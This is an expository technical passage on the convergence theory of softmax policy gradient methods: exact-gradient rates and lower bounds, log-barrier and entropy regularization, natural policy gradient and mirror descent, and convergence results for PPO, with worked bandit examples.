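With finite logits, a softmax policy gives every action positive probability. If training also starts in every state with positive probability, the gradient can be zero only when all advantages are zero, which means the policy is optimal. The risk is that the logits diverge toward a suboptimal deterministic policy while the gradient shrinks toward zero.

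### Convergence in the limit

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this does not happen. Their theorem has four hypotheses:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the policy has a logit for each pair.
- The learner follows the exact gradient.
- The start distribution $\mu$ gives every state a positive probability.
- The step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, which is about $10^{-7}$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

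From any finite starting logits, the value of every state then tends to its optimal value. The proof is by contradiction. In outline:

1. Steps this small never lower the value of any state. Values are bounded, so they converge to limits $V^{\infty}(s)$, and the action values converge to limits $Q^{\infty}(s,a)$.
2. Suppose that the limit is not optimal. Then in some state there is a better action, one with $Q^{\infty}(s,a)>V^{\infty}(s)$.
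3. The gradient tends to zero. The visit frequency stays above $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ and the better action's advantage tends to a positive number, so the action's probability must tend to zero.
4. But a positive advantage raises the action's logit at every step from some point on. Its probability can vanish only if other logits grow without limit. These must belong to actions whose value equals $V^{\infty}(s)$, since all other actions lose their probability too.
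5. Weighted by probability, the advantages in a state sum to zero, so the changes in its logits do as well. Actions worse than $V^{\infty}(s)$ eventually become negligible next to the better action. Its upward push then outweighs their downward push, and the remaining logits must fall on balance. This contradicts step 4.

The argument does not show how many steps convergence takes. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the number could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

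### The rate and its constant

Mei and colleagues supplied the first rate. For a bandit with a single best arm $a^*$, they proved a version of gradient domination in which the best arm's probability appears as a factor:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\|\;\ge\;\pi_\theta(a^*)\times\text{shortfall}.$$

The rest follows in a few lines. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each step raises the expected reward by at least one fifth of the squared gradient. Let $\delta_t$ be the shortfall after $t$ steps and $c$ the lowest probability that the best arm has at any time during training. Then $\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-c^2\delta_t^2/5$, so $1/\delta_t$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ per step, and

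$$\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

The limit theorem ensures that $c$ is positive but gives no explicit lower bound on it. Positivity follows because the best arm's probability is never zero and tends to 1. If training starts with $K$ equally likely arms, the best arm's probability only rises, so $c=1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. For other starting policies, $c$ depends on the whole course of training.

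The inequality cannot hold in general without the factor, as an example from Mei and colleagues shows. Three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of $2\epsilon$, $1/2-2\epsilon$ and $1/2$. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the shortfall approaches 1, while the gradient's norm is at most $3\epsilon$.

For a full MDP, with $c$ now the lowest probability of the optimal action in any state at any step, the theorem is

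$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\rho)\le\frac{16\,|\mathcal S|}{c^2(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\mu}}{\mu}\Big\|_\infty^2\,\Big\|\frac1\mu\Big\|_\infty.$$

The ratio being squared is a distribution mismatch coefficient, written $D$ as before. In the earlier problem with 100 states, uniform starts and $\gamma=0.99$, getting within 1 of the optimum takes at most $1.6\times10^{17}D^2/c^2$ steps. Even with $c=1$, this is about six times the bound for projected gradient ascent.

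A better proof could improve the constants but not the order $1/t$. Mei and colleagues show that in a bandit whose best arm has a reward $\Delta$ higher than the second-best, the shortfall is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$. The case of two arms with rewards 1 and 0 shows why. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better arm, a small step of size $\eta$ raises $p$ by about $2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. Near the optimum, each step therefore reduces the shortfall $1-p$ by an amount roughly proportional to its square, so each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

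### Three arms

Every step makes the better arm more likely when there are only two, but with three arms the best one can lose probability for a long time while the expected reward rises.

Let the rewards be 1, 0.8 and 0, and the current probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The expected reward is 0.74, so the derivatives for the three logits are

$$0.02\times0.26=0.0052,\qquad 0.90\times0.06=0.054,\qquad 0.08\times(-0.74)=-0.0592.$$

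The first arm has the largest advantage, but the second is 45 times as likely, so the second arm's logit rises about ten times as fast. Because probabilities depend only on differences between logits, a step of size 2/5 lowers the best arm's probability from 0.02 to 0.0197, even though it raises the expected reward from 0.74 to about 0.7425.

If training continues with the same step size, the best arm's probability falls for more than 400 steps, to about 0.008. By then the third arm's probability is almost zero, the expected reward is close to 0.8, and the second arm has hardly any advantage left. The best arm then slowly recovers, reaching a probability of one half after about 1,800 steps. For about 1,500 of these steps the expected reward stays between 0.79 and 0.81, so anyone watching only the reward might conclude that training had finished.

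Mei and colleagues work out when the recovery begins. For rewards $r_1>r_2>r_3$, the best arm's probability never falls again once it is at least

$$\frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)}$$

times that of the worst arm. Here the threshold is 2, and the ratio starts at 0.25. If the second arm paid 0.99, the threshold would be 49.5. Close competition between the top two arms makes the detour longer, even though less reward is then at stake.

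The initial policy matters as much. Mei and colleagues trained on three arms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from two different policies that both gave the worst arm a probability of 0.94. When the best arm started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, training took more than 7,000 steps just to move away from a policy that almost always chose the second-best arm.

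The bound $5/(c^2t)$ is loose for such detours. With $c\approx0.008$, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 only after more than 7 million steps, whereas the run in the example needs roughly 2,000. The recovery time is controlled by the lowest probability, $c$, but it grows roughly as $1/c$, while the number of steps the bound requires grows as $1/c^2$.

### Exponential time with exact gradients

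Starting with equal probabilities is enough to prevent the detour in a bandit but not in an MDP, where the value of an action also depends on what the policy does later. An action can be bad under the current policy but optimal once the policy has improved in other states.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, turned this into a lower bound. The learner has the exact gradient, starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and trains from a uniform distribution over states. Its step size $\eta$ is below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$, a range that includes the steps allowed by the limit theorem. For any $\gamma$ above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states, there is an MDP with at most three actions per state in which the learner needs at least

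$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the optimal value of the important states is close to 1, so a shortfall of 0.07 is a modest target.

For a fixed discount factor, the count is a power of the number of states, and the exponent grows exponentially with the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each time $c_2/(1-\gamma)$ increases by 1, the exponent doubles, for instance from $|\mathcal S|^2$ to $|\mathcal S|^4$ and then to $|\mathcal S|^8$.

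The MDP is a chain of main states, whose length is proportional to the horizon. At its bottom are states where the right action pays nearly 1 and the wrong one nearly −1. Each main state $s$ further up offers three actions:

- Cash out: take a reward of about 0.5 and end the episode.
- Continue: receive nothing now and move toward state $s-1$. This is optimal everywhere, because it leads down the chain to the reward of nearly 1.
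- Gamble: take very slightly less than the cash-out reward, usually end the episode, and with a small probability move toward state $s-2$.

A connecting state on each link offers one more chance to take about 0.5 and stop.

At first the policy acts badly further down the chain, so continuing from state $s$ is worth less than cashing out. The gradient correctly lowers the logit for continuing until the policy has learned what to do in state $s-2$. Continuing then becomes slightly better than cashing out, and its probability starts to rise.

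The three logits in a state start at zero and always sum to zero. If learning state $s-2$ took $t$ steps, the logits in state $s$ for continuing and cashing out have both fallen to about $-\tfrac12\ln t$, and the logit for gambling has risen to about $\ln t$. The probability of continuing is then about $t^{-1.5}$, ignoring factors that depend on the step size and the horizon. A softmax policy needs on the order of $1/q$ steps to recover an action whose probability has fallen to $q$, so learning state $s$ takes about $t^{1.5}$ steps.

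The delays compound. If the first states take 1,000 steps, then, ignoring constant factors, the successive times for every second state after them are about $10^{4.5}$, $10^{6.8}$, $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$ steps. In the actual construction, Li and colleagues make the first delay long by using many copies of the bottom states, so each copy receives only a small share of the visits.

Early in the run, continuing is the worse choice given the rest of the current policy, so even exact gradients lower its probability. By the time continuing becomes the better choice, $\pi(a|s)$ is tiny, and progress is slow because the gradient is multiplied by this factor. Coverage is not the obstacle, since with uniform starts the mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states. Projected gradient ascent does not have the factor $\pi(a|s)$, and its step count is polynomial in the same quantities.

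The result is an extreme worst case. Li and colleagues omit the numerical constants as uninformative, but the conditions in their proof imply more than $10^{46}$ states. It would be a mistake to use the formula to estimate a particular system's training time. But the mechanism requires only a long chain of decisions in which each correct choice looks bad until the policy has learned the later ones.

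### Larger steps

Small step sizes account for part of the enormous step counts. Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, removed the restriction and proved the $1/t$ rate for any constant step size. Earlier proofs relied on the smoothness of the value function, which holds the steps down. Liu and colleagues instead measure directly how much each update improves each state. If the optimal policy is unique, and training and evaluation use the same start distribution $\mu$, their bound is

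$$V^*(\mu)-V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\mu)\le\frac1t\,\frac{|\mathcal A|\,D}{(1-\gamma)^3\kappa^2}\Big(1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta\min_s\mu(s)}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ plays the role of $c$. In the 100-state problem with four actions, the step size used by Mei and colleagues now gives about $3\times10^{13}D/\kappa^2$ steps for a shortfall of 1. A step size of 1 gives $8\times10^{6}D/\kappa^2$.

The bound's weakness is $\kappa$, which is again the lowest probability that the optimal actions have during the run, and so also depends on the step size. Liu and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ can be very small, citing the chain of Li and colleagues as the example. They also prove that no constant step size, however large, can make the method converge faster than order $1/t$.

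Step sizes that grow during training can give a linear rate, in which each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the shortfall. In the two-arm bandit, dividing the step size by $p(1-p)$ cancels the shrinking gradient, so the logits move by the same amount every time and the shortfall falls by a roughly constant factor. Liu and colleagues prove a linear rate for general MDPs. Their rule finds the largest product of action probability and advantage in each state, then sets the step size from the smallest of these, so it requires exact knowledge of every state. The guaranteed fraction is proportional to $\kappa$, so a policy stuck near a bad action can still take very long to escape.

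Noisy gradients complicate the choice of step size, though perhaps less than expected. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a 2024 proof that softmax training on a bandit converges in the limit with any constant step size, even if the learner sees only sampled rewards.

### Log-barrier regularization

Regularization counteracts small action probabilities by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for keeping every action reasonably likely. Up to a constant, the log-barrier objective $L_\lambda$ of Agarwal and colleagues is the usual training objective plus $\lambda$ times the average log-probability of an action, taken over all states and actions. The second term adds $\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}-\pi_\theta(a|s)\big)$ to the derivative with respect to each logit. As an action's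 probability tends to zero, this upward push approaches $\lambda/(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$ rather than zero.

Gradient domination can then be used again. Suppose that the gradient of $L_\lambda$ is no larger than $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$. Every action with a positive advantage must then have a probability of at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$, because at any lower probability both terms of its derivative would be positive and their sum would exceed the limit. Given this lower bound, a small derivative implies a small advantage, at most $2\lambda/(\mu(s)|\mathcal S|)$. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is therefore at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$.

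That remaining shortfall is the bias, the price of maximizing $L_\lambda$ in place of the reward. To keep it below $\epsilon$, Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda=\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2D)$ and show that the best policy found in

$$T\ge\frac{320\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}\,D^2$$

steps is ε-optimal. The count is polynomial in every quantity, and no hidden probability appears in it. It is still about $5\times10^{19}D^2$ for a shortfall of 1 in the 100-state problem. Halving the permitted shortfall halves $\lambda$ and quadruples the number of steps.

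In the three-armed bandit, a barrier with $\lambda=0.1$ makes the best arm's probability rise from the first step, but training settles at an expected reward of about 0.94. With $\lambda=0.01$, the final reward is about 0.993, but the barrier is too weak to stop the probability from falling at first.

### Entropy regularization

Practitioners more often use the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The learner receives this entropy, multiplied by a temperature $\tau$, as a bonus at every step.

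In a bandit, the policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus has logits $r(a)/\tau$. The objective therefore reaches its maximum at finite logits, whereas without the bonus it approaches its maximum only as the logits diverge. Near the maximum, the size of the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of the remaining shortfall, whereas without the bonus it is proportional to the shortfall itself. For a shortfall of $10^{-4}$, the square root is 100 times as large. Mei and colleagues use this stronger bound to prove a linear convergence rate for MDPs in which every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The bonus helps even when gradients are exact, so its benefit is not limited to encouraging exploration.

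The linear rate applies to the regularized objective, whose optimal policy differs from the one that maximizes reward alone. In an MDP, the entropy bonus totals at most $\tau\ln|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, so the regularized optimum falls short of the maximum expected discounted reward by at most that amount. With four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, a $\tau$ of at most about 0.007 guarantees a shortfall below 1.

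A small temperature removes the bias but also weakens the guarantee. For bandits, the proven bound shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2\tau\eta c}$ per step, where $\tau\eta$ is at most 1 and $c$ is now the lowest probability of *any* arm during training. This cannot exceed the rarest arm's probability under the final policy. For the arms that pay 1, 0.8 and 0, the final policy is:

| Temperature τ | Probability of the best arm | Shortfall in reward | Probability of the rarest arm |
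|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.024 | $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0036 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.02 | 0.99995 | $9\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-22}$ |

The bound takes at least 12,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$ at $\tau=0.1$, and more than $10^{21}$ steps at $\tau=0.02$. An actual run may be much faster, since the rarest arm contributes almost nothing to the reward, but the theorem does not prove that it will be.

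Entropy also protects rare actions less than the log barrier does. In a nearly deterministic policy, the entropy bonus exerts an upward pull of about $1.4\times10^{-5}\,\tau$ on an action with probability $10^{-6}$, because the softmax factor shrinks this pull too. In the three-armed bandit, the log barrier's pull on the same action is about $\lambda/3$. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that entropy might not give a rate polynomial in all the relevant quantities. The linear rate does not refute this, because the fraction of the error removed at each step can be exponentially small.

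Liu and colleagues later proved the linear rate for a wider range of step sizes. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) derives gradient domination without requiring a separate logit for every state and action. Its constant gets worse as $\tau$ falls and as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix averaged over the policy's own actions approaches zero. For a single state with one logit per action, that eigenvalue would be the smallest action probability, so this is a more general form of the same weakness.

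Mei and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias, both for bandits. One is to train with entropy first and then switch it off. At any fixed temperature, the regularized optimum makes the best arm the most likely one, so the second stage starts from a good policy and converges to the true optimum at the $1/t$ rate. The first stage takes on the order of $e^{1/\tau}$ steps, so a higher temperature shortens it. With exact gradients, however, starting from a uniform policy gives the same benefit without the first stage.

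The other way is to lower the temperature gradually, in proportion to $1/\log t$. The usual proof then fails. It requires every action's probability to stay above a fixed positive level, but the probabilities of inferior actions go to zero as the policy converges to the true optimum. Mei and colleagues proved only a partial bound, which depends on how quickly the smallest probability vanishes. They conjectured that the method converges faster than $1/t$ in some cases, as it did in their simulations, and left its behavior in general MDPs as an open problem.

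## Natural policy gradient and mirror descent

The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, cancels the factor $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ in the softmax gradient rather than compensating for it as a regularizer does. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the logits move, but equal moves can change the policy by very different amounts. In a two-armed bandit, adding 1 to the better arm's logit raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.001 to only 0.0027. NPG instead measures a step by how much it changes the policy.

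The measure comes from the Fisher information matrix. With $u_{s,a}$ short for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, it is

$$F=\sum_s d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,u_{s,a}u_{s,a}^{\top}.$$

For a small parameter change $v$, the number $\tfrac12 v^\top F v$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The KL divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. NPG multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix, so with step size $\eta$ it changes the parameters by

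$$\eta\,F^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho).$$

The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse. $F$ has no ordinary inverse here, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

Consider a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0 and one adjustable logit, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the arm with reward 1. The gradient of expected reward and the Fisher information both equal $p(1-p)$. The natural gradient is their quotient, which is 1 whether $p$ is 0.001 or 0.999, so a poor policy no longer gets a tiny step.

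### Multiplicative weights

For a tabular softmax policy, $F$ consists of a separate block for each state, equal to the state's visit frequency times a matrix $M_s$ that depends only on the action probabilities. The gradient for that state is the same block multiplied by the advantages and divided by $1-\gamma$. The pseudoinverse therefore cancels the visit frequency and the action probabilities together. Apart from a constant per state that does not affect the policy, each logit rises by $\eta A^{(t)}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so

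$$\pi^{(t+1)}(a|s)=\pi^{(t)}(a|s)\,\frac{\exp\big(\eta A^{(t)}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning, which keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by the exponential of the option's latest gain.

In the three-armed bandit with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, the advantages are 0.26, 0.06 and −0.74. With the same step size of 2/5, the two updates give:

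| | Best arm | Second arm | Worst arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.0200 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.740 |
| After a softmax gradient step | 0.0197 | 0.904 | 0.077 | 0.7425 |
| After an NPG step | 0.0221 | 0.919 | 0.059 | 0.757 |

The best arm now gains probability from the first step. Its logit rises by 0.08 more than the second arm's at each step, so it overtakes the second arm after 48 steps and reaches 99% probability after about 105. Softmax gradient ascent needed about 1,800 steps to reach 50%.

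### The proof

Agarwal and colleagues prove that NPG with exact gradients, equal initial probabilities and any fixed step size $\eta>0$ satisfies

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{(T)}(\rho)\le\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

The proof uses the update rule to write the advantage as a logarithm, $A^{(t)}(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^{(t+1)}(a|s)\,Z_t(s)}{\pi^{(t)}(a|s)}$, and then proceeds as follows.

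1. The average advantage under the current policy is zero, so by Jensen's inequality $\log Z_t(s)\ge0$ in every state.
2. Apply the performance difference lemma to the new and old policies. Whatever the start distribution, one step raises the value by at least $(1-\gamma)/\eta$ times the average of $\log Z_t(s)$ over the starting states. No step lowers the value of any state.
3. Apply the lemma again, this time to an optimal policy and the current one. Writing $d^*$ for the states an optimal policy visits,
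$$V^*(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s\|\pi^{(t)}_s)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s\|\pi^{(t+1)}_s)+\log Z_t(s)\big].$$
4. Use step 2 with $d^*$ as the start distribution to bound the last term by $\big(V^{(t+1)}(d^*)-V^{(t)}(d^*)\big)/(1-\gamma)$.
5. Sum over all $T$ steps. The KL terms cancel in pairs, leaving at most the initial divergence, which is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ when the policy starts uniform. The value terms also cancel, leaving a total improvement of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.
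6. Divide by $T$ to bound the average shortfall. The last policy is the best one, so the bound applies to it too.

If the step size $\eta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$, then $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps are enough to reach an ε-optimal policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, that is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of states.

The bound also covers the chain that takes exponential time under softmax gradient ascent. With $\gamma=0.97$ and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, NPG needs at most about 64,000 steps to bring the shortfall below 0.07 on the original scale. The logit for continuing down the chain still falls at first, but once continuing becomes the better choice, the logit rises at a rate that depends only on the advantage, however small the probability of continuing has become.

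### Where the coverage condition went

The mismatch coefficient $D$ does not appear in the bound because the visit frequencies cancel. Agarwal and colleagues require only that states be reachable from the start distribution. But the update needs the exact advantage of every action in every state, including states that the current policy almost never visits.

In the left-right problem, for example, every episode starts on the left, and the initial policy moves right with probability 0.1 and stays on the right with probability 0.01. Softmax gradient ascent needed more than $10^{75}$ steps from there. An NPG update that adds half of each advantage to its logit lowers the expected cost to 2.17 in 15 steps, against an optimum of 2. At first, the probability of moving right drops to about 1 in 8,000, but the policy for the right state still improves at every step because the update doesn't depend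 on how often the agent visits that state.

A learner that estimates advantages from its own episodes does not have this information. In the 102-state chain with one reward at the far end, the forward action in the last state has an advantage of at least 0.75 from the beginning, and exact NPG uses it immediately. An agent with a chance of around $3^{-100}$ of reaching that state has no data to estimate this advantage from. Dividing the gradient by the visit frequency doesn't help, because it enlarges any error in the gradient by the same factor.

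Agarwal and colleagues also show that the NPG direction solves a regression problem. It is the vector $w$ for which $w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ best fits the advantages in squared error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. A table can fit the advantages exactly, so the weighting does not matter when the advantages are known. It does matter with finite data or too few parameters, and the mismatch coefficient then returns in the paper's bounds for approximate advantages. The 20,000 steps therefore account only for optimization, not for the exploration needed to find out which actions are good.

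### Mirror descent and faster rates

NPG belongs to a family of methods called policy mirror descent. In each state, these methods choose the new action probabilities $p$ that maximize

$$\eta_t\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{(t)}(s,a)-B\big(p,\pi^{(t)}(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $B$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation derived from a convex function. The first term favors actions with high values and the second penalizes moving far from the current policy. If $B$ is the KL divergence, the solution is the multiplicative weights update, with $\eta_t$ in place of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. If $B$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the method adds $\eta_tQ$ to the table of probabilities and projects back to a valid distribution. That is projected gradient ascent without the weighting by visits.

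With a fixed step size, no bound that holds for every problem can improve on NPG's $1/T$ rate. Suppose a bandit has two arms whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, and the initial policy picks each with equal probability. After $T$ steps the shortfall is $\Delta/(1+e^{\eta\Delta T})$. For any fixed $\Delta$ the shortfall eventually falls exponentially, but for each $T$ the bandit with $\Delta=1/(\eta T)$ still has a shortfall of about $0.27/(\eta T)$.

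Increasing the step size during training can give a linear rate, meaning that the shortfall falls by at least a fixed fraction per step. Cen and Chi credit results of this kind to Khodadadian and colleagues, Bhandari and Russo, Lan, and Xiao. This works because, as $\eta$ tends to infinity, the multiplicative update approaches policy iteration, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest value. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall in any state by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it from 100 to 1. The steps have to keep growing because a large early step can lower the logit of an action that later turns out to be best, and only steps of comparable size can undo this quickly. This also makes growing steps risky when the advantages are only estimates.

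Entropy regularization also gives a linear rate, with a fixed step size. The update becomes

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi^{(t)}(a|s)^{\,1-\eta\tau/(1-\gamma)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q^{(t)}_\tau(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $Q_\tau$ includes the entropy bonuses from later steps. The exponent on the old probability shrinks past logits by a constant factor each time, so early mistakes fade. For $\eta\le(1-\gamma)/\tau$ and a uniform start, Cen and Chi report a theorem by Cen and colleagues that bounds the shortfall in every state, measured on the regularized objective, by

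$$\frac{15\,(1+\tau\log|\mathcal A|)}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\eta\tau)^{T-1}.$$

At the largest permitted step size, the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Unlike the linear rate for ordinary softmax gradient ascent with entropy, this rate does not depend on the smallest action probability during training, which could be $10^{-22}$. Lan obtained a similar rate through mirror descent, whereas Cen and colleagues used the fact that the regularized Bellman equation contracts errors.

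With four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, a temperature of 0.0036 costs at most about 0.5 in reward. About 800 steps then reduce the optimization error to another 0.5. The guarantees for a total shortfall of 1 with 100 states are:

| Method, with exact gradients | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|
| Softmax gradient ascent with a log barrier | $5\times10^{19}D^2$ |
| Projected gradient ascent | $2.5\times10^{16}D^2$ |
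| NPG, fixed step size | 20,000 |
| NPG with entropy regularization | about 800 |
| Policy iteration | about 460 |

The fastest method in the table is the classical algorithm that uses no gradient. A finite MDP is easy to solve given exact action values in every state. Gradient methods are useful because they still work when there are too many states to list individually and the policy must be learned from samples.

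### From NPG to TRPO and PPO

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) collects data with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, then looks for a new policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes the average of $w\hat A$. Here $\hat A$ is an estimated advantage and $w=\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. A constraint keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy below a limit $\beta$.

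For small changes, we can replace the objective with its linear approximation and the KL divergence with $\tfrac12v^\top Fv$. The solution is then an NPG step with $\eta=\sqrt{2\beta/(g^\top F^\dagger g)}$, where $g$ is the gradient. In the three-armed bandit, $g^\top F^\dagger g$ is the variance of the reward, 0.0484, so $\beta=0.01$ gives $\eta\approx0.64$. As the policy becomes deterministic, the variance tends to zero, so $\eta$ grows without bound if $\beta$ is fixed. The theorem for NPG assumes a fixed $\eta$ and exact advantages, so it applies to an idealized algorithm related to TRPO, not to TRPO itself.

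Proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoids the Fisher matrix. Its most common version, PPO-Clip, maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(w\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearest endpoint. If the advantage is positive, there is no further gain from raising $w$ above $1+c$. If it is negative, there is none from lowering $w$ below $1-c$. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call the connection to TRPO "rather heuristic". At the start of each round every ratio is 1, so the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. In the three-armed bandit with logits, that step lowers the best arm's probability, as before. PPO-Clip therefore does not inherit NPG's cancellation of the small probability.

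Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves either. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 and 0, the better one has probability 0.02, and $c=0.2$. The better arm's term stops growing once its probability reaches 0.024. But the worse arm's term keeps growing until that arm's probability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.784. By then the better arm's probability is 0.216, more than ten times its starting value.

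### What the PPO theorems prove

Most convergence theorems for PPO-Clip concern stationary points. *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes bounded rewards, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, the gradient tends to zero with probability 1 if the advantage and sampling estimates are unbiased. If they are biased, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient keeps returning to a neighborhood of zero whose size depends on the bias. The proof does not require $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to be bounded, a common assumption that can fail for neural networks. But the gradient can be close to zero at a poor, nearly deterministic softmax policy, so the result doesn't show that PPO-Clip finds a good policy.

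Döring and colleagues explain why reusing data can help. They treat a round of PPO as one true gradient step followed by several approximate ones, and prove that the error of each approximate gradient is at most proportional to the distance from the parameters that generated the data. With exact gradients, $C$ rounds of $K$ steps and a small enough step size $\eta$, the smallest squared gradient is at most

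$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CK}+\frac{\eta^2(K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. Increasing $K$ reduces the first term without new data but increases the second. If the step size is small, the extra steps are worth taking. Their theorem for sampled data adds terms for sampling noise and for errors in the advantage estimates, which further training does not remove. They describe the constants as huge and useful only for understanding the structure.

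A learned critic makes the analysis harder, because the critic's errors affect the policy and each policy change alters the values the critic must learn. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) jointly bound the average squared gradient and the average squared critic error. With suitable step sizes, both fall at the rate $T^{-2/5}$. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many episodes. The bound also contains the factor $(1+1/c)^2$, where $c$ is the clip range, multiplied by the KL divergence permitted within a round. Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 makes that factor 3.4 times larger, so a narrower range does not automatically give a better guarantee.

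Su and colleagues assume that the critic can represent the true values exactly and that every action has at least some fixed probability $p_{\min}$. The second assumption excludes the nearly deterministic policies at which softmax gradients vanish, but it can make one error term very large when there are many actions. That term contains the square of $1/p_{\min}$ unless one can verify a smaller limit on the probability ratios. If each action is a token from a vocabulary of 50,000, then $p_{\min}$ is at most 1/50,000 and the square is at least 2.5 billion. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

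Some versions of PPO-Clip provably reach an optimal policy, but the proofs change the algorithm or restrict the policies. In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) rewrite the clipped objective as a hinge loss, which classification methods use to penalize examples that are not on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin. The sign of the advantage acts as the label and the clip range as the margin. They prove that a policy stored as a table of action probabilities converges to the optimum in the limit, provided that the learner knows the true advantages, every state-action pair appears in the data infinitely often, and no batch contains two actions from the same state.

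Their algorithm also solves each clipped problem by entropic mirror descent instead of ordinary gradient steps on logits. In their version for neural networks, each inner step multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its estimated advantage times a step size, as in NPG, until clipping stops that action's updates. Clipping only determines how many such steps an action receives, so the clip range changes the constant in their $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the best policy found, but not the rate itself. Because these inner steps also cancel the small probabilities, the theorem provides little information about PPO-Clip with ordinary gradient steps.

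Two more recent results cover methods closer to gradient steps. According to Döring and colleagues, Yin Liu and colleagues proved gradient domination in 2025 by keeping action probabilities away from zero. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a simplified algorithm, PPO-Lite, converges globally when the policy is a softmax with linear scores, the KL penalty is estimated and the clipping thresholds are wide enough.

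### What implementations change

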